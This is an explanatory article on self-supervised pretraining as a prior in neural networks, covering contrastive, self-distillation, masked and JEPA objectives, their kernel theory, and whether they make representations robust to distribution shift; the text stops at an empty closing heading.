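# Self-supervised learning as prior knowledge, and whether it makes representations robust

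## What self-supervised learning, priors and robustness mean

Self-supervised learning trains neural networks on targets that a program computes from the data, so nobody has to label the examples by hand. A network might learn to fill in the missing part of a photograph or predict the next word of a text. Engineers mostly use the method for pretraining, in which the network first learns from a large unlabelled collection and then adapts to a task with few labelled examples.

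Training labels don't always determine which rule a network learns, and pretraining can affect the outcome. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, imagine a set of pet photographs in which 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. The rule "indoors means cat, outdoors means dog" gets 90% of the labels right. A network that follows this rule and memorises the exceptions gets all of them right, and so does a network that recognises the animals. The two networks differ only on other photographs, such as those from a kennel with indoor runs, where the first network calls most of the dogs cats.

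The labels alone don't determine which rule a network learns, and pretraining may help determine it. An encoder that already separates muzzles and ears from sofas and lawns might make the animal rule the easier one to learn. Researchers disagree about how much this happens and about where the robustness of pretrained models comes from. Some credit the self-supervised objective, others the architecture and the hand-picked image alterations, and others the training data.

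### Encoders, linear probes and fine-tuning

An encoder is a network that maps an input to a vector of numbers, called the input's representation. ResNet-50, a common image network, turns each photograph into 2,048 numbers. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Ericsson, Gouk and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual workflow. A program derives targets from unlabelled data, and engineers train the encoder together with a small output network, called the head, to predict them. They then replace the head with a new one for the task they care about.

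They can train the new head in two ways. For a linear probe, they freeze the encoder and fit only a linear classifier to the labels. The probe's accuracy shows how much of the relevant information a weighted sum can extract from the representation. The problem of the cats and dogs remains, because the probe can use either the animal or the room if the representation holds both. In fine-tuning, they also update the encoder's weights. Ericsson and colleagues point out that with a small learning rate these weights tend to end up near their pretrained values, which is how knowledge passes from pretraining to the task. Results are mixed on which method works better, though fine-tuning becomes more reliable with more labels.

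### The families of objective

Contrastive methods train an encoder to tell which images belong together. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which makes two altered versions, or views, of each photograph by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. Two views of the same photograph form a positive pair, and the other views in the batch serve as negatives. The loss falls as the pair's vectors become more similar to each other than to the negatives' vectors. A batch of 8,192 photographs gives every positive pair 16,382 negatives. On ImageNet, the field's standard test, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, a linear probe on SimCLR's representations reached 76.5% accuracy, as good as a ResNet-50 trained on the labels.

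Self-distillation doesn't use negatives. In BYOL, the method from *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020), an "online" network receives one view of a photograph and predicts the output of a "target" network for another view. The target is a slow average of the online network's past weights. After each step, it keeps at least 99.6% of its old values and takes the rest from the online network. A network that outputs the same vector for every image would make perfect predictions but learn nothing, a failure called collapse. BYOL's loss contains no term to prevent this. Grill and colleagues never saw collapse in their experiments, and they offer a hypothesis, but no proof, for why. BYOL grew out of the finding that a network trained to predict the outputs of a random, untrained network reached 18.8% on the ImageNet probe, while the random network itself reached 1.4%.

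DINO, described in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), applies a similar scheme to vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. Its attention maps show which parts of the image the network draws information from. According to *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025), these maps look remarkably like outlines of the objects, although DINO is trained without any outlines. SimCLR, BYOL and DINO are all joint-embedding methods, because they make the representations of a positive pair agree or predict each other.

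Masked prediction hides part of an input and trains the model to restore it. Ericsson and colleagues explain that this assumes a model that knows the domain well can infer some of what is missing from context. Masked autoencoders hide patches of an image and reconstruct the pixels. The language model BERT learned by filling in words blanked out of a text. GPT models learn by next-token prediction, which means predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. Sources differ on whether next-token prediction is self-supervised. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* counts the objectives of both BERT and GPT as self-supervised pretraining, whereas Fleissner, Ghoshdastidar and Kpotufe (2026), in *An Analysis of Self-Supervised Pre-Training with Dependent Samples*, call next-token prediction "more of a supervised problem" and leave it out of their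 theory, which concerns altered copies of the same input. Next-token prediction is self-supervised under the definition at the start of this section, because its targets come from unlabelled text.

Latent prediction also hides part of the input, but the model predicts the representation of the hidden part instead of its pixels. The best-known design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. In a photo of a dog on a lawn, a masked autoencoder is penalized for every misplaced blade of grass, but a JEPA doesn't have to predict the blades if the target representation leaves out such detail.

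### What "prior" means

In Bayesian statistics a prior is a probability distribution over hypotheses, fixed before the data arrive. For a neural network the hypotheses are settings of the weights *w*, and training on labelled data *D* amounts to minimising

−log p(*D* | *w*) − log p(*w*).

The first term grows when the weights fit the labels badly, and the second grows when the prior gives those weights a low probability. In practice the prior is usually uninformative. For example, weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights, corresponds to a prior shaped like a bell curve centred on zero.

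Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Train Your Loss*, instead learned an informative prior from pretraining. They trained a SimCLR encoder a little further, fitted a Gaussian distribution to the weights it had along the way, and widened that distribution to allow for differences between the old and new tasks. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this prior outperformed one with the same centre and an equal spread in all directions. Pretraining had therefore supplied both a good starting point for the weights and information about the directions in which they could move without much harm.

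Most of the literature on pretraining uses "prior" more loosely, to mean an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions over others before it sees the task's labels. This sense includes the Bayesian one. Architecture is one source of inductive bias. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small filters across the whole image, which builds in the assumption that a cat's ear looks the same in any corner. The self-supervised task is another source, and Ericsson and colleagues write that designing one "requires and exploits human prior knowledge about structure in the data". Inductive bias can also do harm, and *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) lists it among the reasons networks fail on unfamiliar data.

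Researchers disagree about whether pretrained weights alone make a strong prior. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues consider them a very limited one, because a good optimiser should reach the same solution from any starting point unless several solutions have the same training loss. That exception may be important, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove, for logistic regression, that when many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, the starting weights determine which one gradient descent reaches. In their proof, though, this changes predictions only on inputs that differ in kind from the training data.

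"Prior" can also refer to the order in which a network learns features, from easy to hard. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes language models that learn a simple surface pattern instead of the intended relation, for example that a word like "never" signals a contradiction between two sentences. Carpets and lawns are plausibly also easier to tell apart than cats and dogs, because they differ in colour across most of the picture.

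Self-supervised tasks have easy solutions too. Chen and colleagues noticed that when cropping is the only alteration, colour alone can show whether two crops come from the same photograph, and they conjectured that networks exploit this. Distorting the colours removes this shortcut. As Chen and colleagues raised the distortion from an eighth of its normal strength to full strength, the accuracy of a linear probe on the self-supervised network rose from 59.6% to 63.2%, while the accuracy of a network trained on labels with the same alterations fell from 77.0% to 75.7%. How easy a feature is to learn therefore depends on how the images are altered as well as on the network, so it is hard to attribute a result to the objective alone.

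### Distribution shift and how researchers test for it

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trains on and the data it meets in use. Some shifts only change how often familiar inputs occur (more dogs indoors), while others introduce inputs that the training data could not have contained (night photographs, after training on daytime ones). A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere. Relying on such links is also called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that the effect can harm patients when it occurs in medical models, and that accuracy alone is therefore an insufficient test.

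Average accuracy can hide the problem. Suppose a classifier gets 98% of the indoor cats and outdoor dogs right but only 60% of the outdoor cats and indoor dogs. On a test set with the same nine-to-one proportions as the training set, its average accuracy is 94.2%. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, is 60%. A classifier that labeled every indoor animal a cat and every outdoor animal a dog would average 90%, with a worst-group accuracy of zero.

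Most of the public test sets for robustness in vision are variations on ImageNet:

| Test set | What it tests |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures, cartoons and other renditions of some ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches of ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, from 200 classes |
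| ImageNet-C | ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur, simulated weather or digital artefacts |
| ObjectNet | Objects in a variety of scenes, with 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet |
| WILDS | Shifts from practical applications, such as wildlife cameras in new places or tissue slides from a new hospital |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land, with backgrounds that mostly match the bird in training |

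*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to synthetic changes, such as added noise, predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best. A good result on ImageNet-C is therefore little reason to expect a good result on ObjectNet.

ImageNet-A needs particular care because its makers selected images that a model got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than a ResNet-50 score near chance on it, and that scores climb steeply above that accuracy. Selecting images this way may also collect wrong labels. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on ImageNet's validation set, where human relabelling found 11.1% of labels to be wrong. Among the images that all 66 supervised classifiers got wrong, the share was 61%. ImageNet-A itself seems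 to have avoided this problem, perhaps because people checked its images by hand. Its estimated error rate, based on one annotator's blind labels, is 10%, with a confidence interval from 5% to 16%.

### Accuracy on the line and effective robustness

A model that is more accurate on ordinary test data is usually more accurate on shifted data too, by a predictable amount. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on ordinary test data. With both axes stretched near 0% and 100%, the points fell close to a straight line. For the 219 models tested on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, the fit had an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect line. Training longer, changing hyperparameters or adding more data of the same kind moved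 a model only along the line.

The pattern has exceptions. On the tissue slides in WILDS, models that were 95% accurate at the familiar hospitals had accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. On the wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

Where the line does hold, it supplies a baseline. Taori and colleagues define the effective robustness of a model as

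ρ = accuracy under shift − β(ordinary accuracy),

where β is the accuracy under shift that the line predicts. Take an invented shift that cuts every standard model's odds of a correct answer to a third. A model with 75% ordinary accuracy has odds of 3 to 1, so the line predicts odds of 1 to 1 under shift, or 50%. A pretrained model with the same 75% scores 58%. Its effective robustness is 8 points.

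The raw drop in accuracy would be misleading here, since a classifier that guessed at random between cat and dog would lose nothing. The pretrained model loses 17 points, from 75% to 58%. A standard model with 95% ordinary accuracy loses only 9, because the shift reduces its odds of being correct from 19:1 to about 6.3:1, or 86%. But the standard model is exactly on the line, so its effective robustness is zero.

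High effective robustness does not make a model useful either, because a training method can raise it while lowering accuracy everywhere. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted data that a method causes. Models trained to withstand tiny adversarial changes to pixels had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test with neighbouring video frames. But the ResNet-50 models among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than without this training.

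A more serious difficulty for the study of pretraining is that what counts as "ordinary" test data depends on a model's training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared ImageNet-trained models with CLIP models trained on a dataset called YFCC. CLIP models learn to match images with captions. Both groups were tested on ImageNet-V2. The YFCC models appeared more robust when the baseline was ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when the baseline was accuracy on held-out YFCC images.

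Shi and colleagues recommend predicting shifted accuracy from accuracy on both ordinary test sets together. In a parallel comparison on small photographs, this reduced the apparent advantage of ImageNet-trained models over CIFAR-10-trained ones on one shifted test set, CIFAR-10.2. The ImageNet-trained models' average effective robustness fell from 3.91 points to 0.56. A pretrained model's advantage of a few points may therefore reflect the choice of baseline, unless the models compared learned from the same data.

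## How a self-supervised objective turns an assumption into a representation

Every self-supervised objective contains an assumption about which differences between inputs don't matter. For example, engineers who train an encoder to match two recoloured crops of the same cat photo assume that position and colour won't matter for later tasks. For contrastive methods, we can work out by hand how this assumption leads to the finished representation.

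*From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) traces the idea to 1936, when Harold Hotelling looked for a weighted sum of each of two sets of measurements, chosen so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. One of his examples used schoolchildren's reading and arithmetic scores. Self-supervised learning replaces the weighted sums with neural networks and makes both sets of measurements from a single input.

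### The InfoNCE loss

SimCLR and many other contrastive methods minimise a loss called InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues proposed in 2018:

L = E[ −log ( sim(*a*, *b*) / ( sim(*a*, *b*) + Σᵢ sim(*a*, *n*ᵢ) ) ) ],

where sim(*a*, *b*) = exp( *h*(*a*)·*h*(*b*) / τ ).

Here *a* and *b* are a positive pair, and *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on are the negatives. SimCLR scales the encoder's output *h* to length 1, so the dot product *h*(*a*)·*h*(*b*) is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The temperature τ controls how steeply similarity rises with the dot product. A view with a dot product of 0.9 is about 1.5 times as similar to *a* as a view with 0.5 when τ = 1, and about 55 times as similar when τ = 0.1.

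The fraction is the probability the model assigns to *b* being the partner of *a*, out of *b* and the negatives. Its negative logarithm is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. E is the average over positive pairs and negatives. A collapsed encoder makes all the candidates equally similar to *a*, so with SimCLR's 16,382 negatives its loss is log 16,383, or about 9.7, which is no better than guessing.

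### The positive-pair kernel

Suppose there is unlimited data and the similarity function can take any form. The function with the lowest loss then follows from Bayes' rule. The line-up contains one partner of *a*, which has the distribution p(*b* | *a*), while the other candidates follow the overall distribution of views, p(*b*). If candidate *b*ⱼ is the partner, the probability of the whole line-up is

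[ p(*b*ⱼ | *a*) / p(*b*ⱼ) ] × ( the product of p(*b*ₖ) over all candidates ).

The product in the second bracket is the same whichever candidate is the partner, so it cancels. The probability that *b*ⱼ is the partner is therefore its ratio p(*b*ⱼ | *a*) / p(*b*ⱼ), divided by the sum of these ratios over the line-up. A logarithmic loss is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The best similarity function is thus proportional, for each *a*, to

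K(*a*, *b*) = p(*b* | *a*) / p(*b*) = p(*a*, *b*) / ( p(*a*) p(*b*) ).

*Contrastive Learning Can Find an Optimal Basis for Approximately View-Invariant Functions* (Johnson, El Hanchi and Maddison, 2022) calls K the positive-pair kernel. A kernel is a similarity function that equals the dot product of its two inputs' feature vectors, for some choice of features. K(*a*, *b*) is 3 if the two views occur as a positive pair three times as often as they would by chance, and 0 if they never occur as one.

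Other contrastive losses lead to the same kernel. The simplest to analyse is the spectral contrastive loss, which HaoChen, Wei and two co-authors introduced in 2021 and which has no exponential:

L = −2 E₊[ *h*(*a*)·*h*(*b*) ] + E₋[ ( *h*(*a*)·*h*(*b*) )² ].

E₊ is the average over positive pairs, and E₋ is the average over pairs of unrelated views. Averaging over unrelated pairs weighted by K gives the same result as averaging over positive pairs, so the loss equals E₋[ ( *h*(*a*)·*h*(*b*) − K(*a*, *b*) )² ] minus a constant. Minimising it fits the encoder's dot products to K by least squares.

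### The features that change least between views

K has one value for every pair of views, and an encoder with *d* outputs can usually only approximate it. To see which part of K the encoder keeps, imagine a random walk that jumps from each view to one that could have been its partner. Let *f* be a feature, meaning a rule that assigns a number to every view. It is an eigenfunction of the walk if one jump multiplies its expected value by a constant λ, the eigenvalue:

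E[ *f*(*b*) | *a* ] = λ *f*(*a*), with λ between 0 and 1.

Scale *f* so that its mean square is 1. Its average squared disagreement within positive pairs is then

E[ ( *f*(*a*) − *f*(*b*) )² ] = 1 + 1 − 2 E[ *f*(*a*) *f*(*b*) ] = 2 − 2λ.

A feature with λ = 1 always has the same value in both views of a pair, and a feature with λ = 0 differs as much between paired views as between unrelated ones. For every feature except the constant one, λ is also the correlation between its values in the two views, the quantity Hotelling maximised.

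The eigenfunctions form a complete set of uncorrelated features, so for a fixed *a* the kernel is a weighted sum of them. The weight of *f*ᵢ is the average of K(*a*, *b*) *f*ᵢ(*b*) over all views *b*, which works out as E[ *f*ᵢ(*b*) | *a* ], or λᵢ *f*ᵢ(*a*). This gives

K(*a*, *b*) = Σᵢ λᵢ *f*ᵢ(*a*) *f*ᵢ(*b*).

The best least-squares approximation with *d* terms keeps the *d* largest eigenvalues, so an encoder that minimises the spectral loss computes the *d* features that change least between views. HaoChen and colleagues obtained this result by treating views as points in a graph, with heavier links between views that are more likely to be paired. InfoNCE needs an extra step because of its exponential. Johnson and colleagues apply kernel PCA, a standard method for extracting the main directions of variation from a similarity function. They prove that kernel PCA on K returns exactly these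 eigenfunctions, each multiplied by √λᵢ.

These losses depend only on dot products, so rotating all the vectors together doesn't change the loss, and a single output of the encoder may mix several features. In *On the Asymptotics of Self-Supervised Pre-training*, Tinati and Tu (2026) show that the rotation doesn't affect the predictions of a linear probe fitted by least squares, as long as the probe with the smallest weights is chosen when several fit equally well.

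### A worked example

Suppose there are four equally likely views, a red circle, a blue circle, a red square and a blue square. In a positive pair, the shape differs with probability *s* and the colour with probability *c*, independently. We code circles as +1 and squares as −1. The expected shape of a circle's partner is (1 − *s*) − *s* = 1 − 2*s*, so shape is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1 − 2*s*. Colour, coded the same way, has eigenvalue 1 − 2*c*. The only other feature is the product of shape and colour, which separates red circles and blue squares from the other two views.

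| Feature | Eigenvalue | Colour varies (*s* = 0.05, *c* = 0.4) | Shape varies (*s* = 0.2, *c* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shape | 1 − 2*s* | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Colour | 1 − 2*c* | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Shape × colour | (1 − 2*s*)(1 − 2*c*) | 0.18 | 0.54 |

When the program that makes the views varies colour, K is 1 + 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.18 = 1.52 for a red circle and a blue circle, and 1 − 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.12 for a red circle and a red square. If the encoder has room for only one feature besides the constant, it keeps shape. If the program varies shape instead, the encoder keeps colour, even though the objects are the same.

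Now suppose the task is to tell circles from squares, and in the labelled data 90% of the circles are red and 90% of the squares are blue. A probe on the shape encoder classifies every example correctly, even if the colours change at test time, because its input doesn't contain colour. A probe on the colour encoder learns to label red shapes as circles. It is 90% accurate on data with the same colour proportions, 50% if the colours are random, and 10% if red and blue are swapped.

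When the task is to name the colour, the colour encoder is perfect. The shape encoder can only predict colour from shape, which gives 90% accuracy on the labelled data and 10% after a swap. So the shape encoder, which was robust for the other task, is fragile for this one.

A larger encoder weakens the effect. With three features besides the constant, both encoders represent shape, colour and their product, and a probe can use any of them. The assumption then affects only the scale of the features. After kernel PCA with varying colour, shape has a variance of 0.9 and colour 0.2, so using colour requires larger weights, and a penalty on large weights makes the probe favour shape.

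InfoNCE behaves similarly. Because of the exponential, two outputs, one for shape and one for colour, are enough to reproduce K exactly in this example. The shape output then has about 7.3 times the variance of the colour output.

### In what sense the features are optimal

Johnson and colleagues assume that the later task has a target function *g* that changes little between views:

E[ ( *g*(*a*) − *g*(*b*) )² ] ≤ ε.

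They then prove that, among all representations with *d* features, the top *d* eigenfunctions are the best choice in two senses. First, this representation minimizes the most that any predictor built from it by a linear probe can vary between views, relative to the predictor's size. Second, it gives the smallest error on the hardest target that satisfies the assumption, where error is the mean squared difference between the target and its best linear approximation.

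The worst-case error is ε / (2(1 − λ)), where λ is the largest eigenvalue among the omitted features. In the example with varying colour, keeping the constant and shape gives 0.625ε. Keeping colour instead of shape would give 5ε, eight times as much. But the bound is uninformative when the task is to predict colour. Colour disagrees between views by 2 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.6 on average, so it satisfies the assumption only if ε is at least 1.6. The bound is then at least 1, which is the error of a probe that ignores the input.

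With a finite number *n* of labelled examples, more features are not always better. In Johnson and colleagues' bound for a probe on *d* features, one term grows in proportion to *d*/√*n*, because the probe has more weights to estimate, and another shrinks as features are added. In Tinati and Tu's model, pretraining beats training on the labelled data alone once the ratio of unlabelled to labelled examples passes a threshold. One part of the excess error is inversely proportional to this ratio, and the other would remain even with a perfect representation. Tinati and Tu assume that some setting of the encoder makes the target an exactly linear function of the encoder's output.

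Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Augmentation-based Self-Supervised Representation Learning via RKHS Approximation and Regression*, describe the image alterations explicitly as a source of prior knowledge. They measure the complexity of a target in a way that depends on the alterations. If the target is Σᵢ *u*ᵢ *f*ᵢ, its squared norm is

Σᵢ *u*ᵢ² / λᵢ.

In the example with varying colour, the squared norm is 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 for shape and 1/0.2 = 5 for colour. Penalising this norm in a regression is equivalent to using a Gaussian prior in which each eigenfunction's coefficient has a variance proportional to its eigenvalue. The penalty therefore corresponds to a prior in the strict Bayesian sense, over functions instead of weights.

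The framework of Zhai and colleagues also covers masked language models. For BERT, the altered input is a sentence with 15% of its words masked, and the target for the full sentence is an average over its masked versions. They split a pretrained model's error into the encoder's error in approximating the space of functions that the alterations favour and the probe's error in estimating the target from the labels. Their bound on this error holds for an encoder of any architecture and size.

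The bound also depends on a quantity Zhai and colleagues call augmentation complexity, κ, which is smaller for stronger alterations. In the example, κ² is the sum of the eigenvalues if the originals are the same four objects. It is 4 when the views are exact copies of the originals, 2.28 with varying colour, and 1 when the alterations remove all information about the originals. In their masking experiments, a smaller κ narrowed the gap between training and test performance, but overly strong masking hurt training performance, so an intermediate strength worked best. κ depends on how the inputs are altered as well as how strongly, but it doesn't indicate which features the alterations favour. In the example, exchanging the values of *s* and *c* leaves κ unchanged but switches the encoder's preference from shape to colour.

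### How closely real training follows the theory

Johnson and colleagues tested their theory on two small problems for which they could calculate K exactly. One used points in overlapping rectangles, and the other used handwritten digits with only a few pixels visible. Trained models recovered the eigenfunctions with several losses, though some needed extra tuning. Recovery got worse when they restricted the form of the similarity function, including in the way SimCLR does implicitly, and when the alterations were weaker.

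Alterations may usually be weak. If two photographs almost never produce the same view, many features have eigenvalues close to 1, and the objective barely distinguishes between them. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the network's inductive biases matter in this case, and other researchers have built counterexamples to explanations that rely on the loss alone.

Agreement between views is also weaker evidence than it seems, because an encoder may find a feature that matches across both views but corresponds to nothing in the scene. Karakasis and Saad warn that flexible functions can produce a correlation between two views that share nothing concrete.

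The optimality proof assumes that views have the same distribution in pretraining and in the later task, which is its most important limit for robustness. A purple triangle has probability zero in the example, so K isn't defined for it and the theory doesn't predict the encoder's output. The analysis explains which familiar features an encoder tends to represent, and this can help a probe stay accurate when the correlations between those features change. It doesn't show that the encoder will recognise familiar features in unfamiliar images.

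### Reconstruction and joint embedding

Masked autoencoders make a different assumption, since their loss falls as they restore more of the input. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches in linear models with exact solutions. In these models, some directions of the input carry useful signal and others carry only irrelevant noise. The alterations add random perturbations to both. A good encoder keeps the useful directions and drops the rest.

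The solutions are easy to compare with one direction of each kind. Let the useful direction have variance *v* and let the alterations perturb it with variance *t*. A joint-embedding method scores this direction by

*v* / (*v* + *t*),

which is the correlation between its values in two views. Reconstruction scores it by

*v*² / (*v* + *t*),

the amount of the input's variance that the altered input can explain along this direction. The irrelevant direction gets a score from the same formula, and the encoder keeps whichever scores higher. The joint-embedding score doesn't depend on the units of measurement, whereas reconstruction favours whatever varies most.

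Suppose the animal in a photograph contributes a variance of 1, which the alterations perturb by 0.25. It scores 0.8 under both methods. If the lawn behind it contributes a variance of 4, a joint-embedding method drops the lawn when the alterations perturb it by more than 1, but reconstruction drops it only when they perturb it by more than 16. If the lawn's variance is instead 0.5, reconstruction drops it even without any perturbation, while a joint-embedding method drops it only when the perturbation exceeds 0.125.

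If the data has a single useful direction, reconstruction and joint embedding need equally well-chosen alterations when the signal and the noise have the same variance. Van Assel and colleagues prove more generally, for several directions, that reconstruction depends less on well-chosen alterations when the irrelevant features are weak, and joint embedding depends less on them when those features are strong. They recommend joint embedding for most real data, arguing that backgrounds and similar irrelevant features are rarely weak, and also when engineers know which alterations to use.

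If the alterations don't change the irrelevant features enough, both kinds of self-supervised model keep those features even with unlimited images. A supervised linear model, by contrast, learns to ignore them given enough labelled examples, whatever the alterations. This result assumes that the noise is independent of the signal. If most cats are photographed indoors, the background helps predict the label, and more photographs of the same kind won't teach a supervised model to ignore it.

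Van Assel and colleagues also tested deep networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, corrupted with pixelation, noise and blur from ImageNet-C. From the mildest to the most severe level, the accuracy of a linear probe fell by an average of 25.1% of its starting value for a masked autoencoder, 12.4% for BYOL and 10.5% for DINO. Under pixelation, the masked autoencoder's accuracy fell from 64.9% to 46.8% and DINO's from 68.7% to 60.2%.

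These results are consistent with the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of the objective, because BYOL used a ResNet and the other two used vision transformers. Masked autoencoders also tend to need fine-tuning to compete with joint-embedding methods, so a linear probe may understate what they have learned.

### LeJEPA and the unknown task

Joint-embedding methods need some protection against collapse, and the choice of protection also shapes the representation. BYOL and DINO rely on a slowly changing target network, for which there is little theoretical guidance. Balestriero and LeCun (2025) instead argue in *LeJEPA* that when the later task is unknown, the vectors should follow an isotropic Gaussian, a bell curve with the same spread in every direction.

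The argument begins with linear probes trained on two representations that contain the same features and have the same total variance, but divide that variance differently. If the labels are noisy, the total variance of a probe's estimated weights is proportional to the sum of 1/λₖ, where λₖ is now the variance of the representation along its *k*-th main direction. This sum is about 5.6 for two features with variances of 1.8 and 0.2, and 2 for two features with a variance of 1 each. Because 1/λ is convex, equal variances always give the smallest sum for a given total variance.

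Equal variances also limit the damage from a penalty on large weights. A penalty of 0.2 in the same units shrinks a task's weight by 17% if the variances are equal. If they are unequal, the weight shrinks by 50% for a task that depends entirely on the weak feature and by 10% for one that depends on the strong feature. Equal variances therefore give the best protection against the worst case, but unequal variances are better if the task is known to depend on the strong feature.

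In the kernel analysis, kernel PCA gives more stable features a larger variance, which biases a penalised probe towards them. Equalising the variances removes this bias among the features the encoder keeps, so the assumption built into the views affects only which features are kept.

Linear probes require equal variances but not a Gaussian shape. To justify the Gaussian shape, Balestriero and LeCun consider methods that predict a label by averaging the labels of nearby examples. If the examples are denser on one side of a query, the average is biased towards the labels on that side. The size of this error depends on how steeply the log density changes, averaged over the distribution. Among distributions with a given total variance, the isotropic Gaussian has the smallest average steepness.

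To train such a representation, LeJEPA combines two loss terms. One brings the vectors of different views of an image together. The other, called SIGReg, projects a batch of vectors onto many random directions and measures how far the distribution along each direction is from a standard bell curve. Only an isotropic Gaussian matches the curve in every direction. Collapsed vectors don't match it in any, so Balestriero and LeCun could remove the target network without causing collapse. A linear probe on a large vision transformer reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet. About 50 smaller networks of eight types all learned useful representations on a ten-class subset without changes to the method.

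The proofs make strong assumptions about the unknown task. For linear probes, the target must be a linear function of the representation plus noise. For nearest neighbours, it must be a smooth function whose slope is, on average, equally strong in every direction. For kernel smoothing, which is a weighted form of nearest-neighbour averaging, the slope and curvature must stay below fixed limits. The nearest-neighbour analysis also requires queries to come from the same distribution as the training examples, which excludes distribution shift.

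All three analyses also assume that the target is a function of the representation, so they can't show that the representation contains the right features. For example, a representation that encodes only backgrounds could be perfectly Gaussian. Whether the representation encodes the animal or the background still depends on the views and on the loss term that pulls their representations together.

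The nearest-neighbour proof also has a technical weakness, because the theorem includes a remainder that may be as large as the term the Gaussian minimises. For kernel smoothing, the Gaussian minimises an upper bound on the worst error, but it may not minimise the error itself.

*SPHERE-JEPA* (Nicollier, Dunitz and colleagues, 2026) disputes the Gaussian conclusion. They allow representations that lie on a curved surface, such as a sphere, and prove that a uniform distribution on the sphere minimises the worst-case error for linear probes, nearest neighbours and one type of kernel regression. For nearest neighbours, they find that the main term of the worst-case error grows without limit for every smooth distribution that covers the whole space, including the Gaussian.

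The two analyses assume different tasks. Balestriero and LeCun fix the average or maximum slope of the target, whereas Nicollier and colleagues fix only a measure of its overall curvature and let the limits on its slope grow with the amount of data. In experiments, the spherical version raised linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet by 1.8 points with a mid-sized vision transformer. It also scored more than six points higher on a texture-retrieval test that Nicollier and colleagues designed to depend on nearest neighbours. On most standard benchmarks, the two versions performed about equally well.

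## The case that learning without labels favours robust features

Researchers who credit self-supervised objectives with robustness attribute two opposing effects to them. They argue that these objectives make an encoder keep features that a network trained on labels could ignore, and that they also remove features that shouldn't matter. For the pet photographs, keeping more features means representing the animal as well as the room, while removing features means choosing views that make the encoder drop the room.

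### Why an objective about the input might keep more

Suppose a classifier has learned only the room, and gives "cat" a probability of 90% for every indoor photograph and 10% for every outdoor one. Under the usual logistic loss, each example changes the weights in proportion to the probability of the wrong answer. The average push towards using the animal is then

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18,

because the room is right for 90% of the photographs and wrong for the rest. At the start of training, with both answers at 50%, the push was 0.5. The incentive to learn the animal has fallen by almost two-thirds, and it disappears if the network memorises the exceptions.

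A training objective based on the input requires more information than one based on labels. A cat-or-dog label carries at most 1 bit, and a label from ImageNet's 1,000 classes carries about 10. An encoder needs 14 bits to pick out the other view of the same image from SimCLR's 16,383 candidates every time. Knowing whether the image shows an indoor or outdoor scene supplies only one of those bits, so the encoder has to find other features. Yuge Shi and colleagues tested this argument in 2022 by training models with and without labels on the same data.

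Some self-supervised objectives require much less information about the image. RotNet rotates each photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains a network to identify the rotation, which takes only 2 bits. A strip of sky along one edge may be enough to identify it. Pixel reconstruction rewards a network for keeping nearly all the information in the image, though it favours whatever varies most.

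Joint-embedding objectives also reward discarding information about how an image was altered. *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows this for SimSiam, a simplified relative of BYOL. If SimSiam's prediction network is optimal, the expected loss equals the variance of the representation across altered versions of the same image, so any trace of the alterations in the representation adds to the loss. Lee and colleagues point out that supervised training has a similar effect, because every altered copy of an image has the same label.

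The 14 bits also don't have to include information about the animal. Wallpaper, furniture and the light from a window could identify a photograph just as well. The argument is a reason to expect the model to learn more features, but not any particular feature.

### Classifiers that model the whole input

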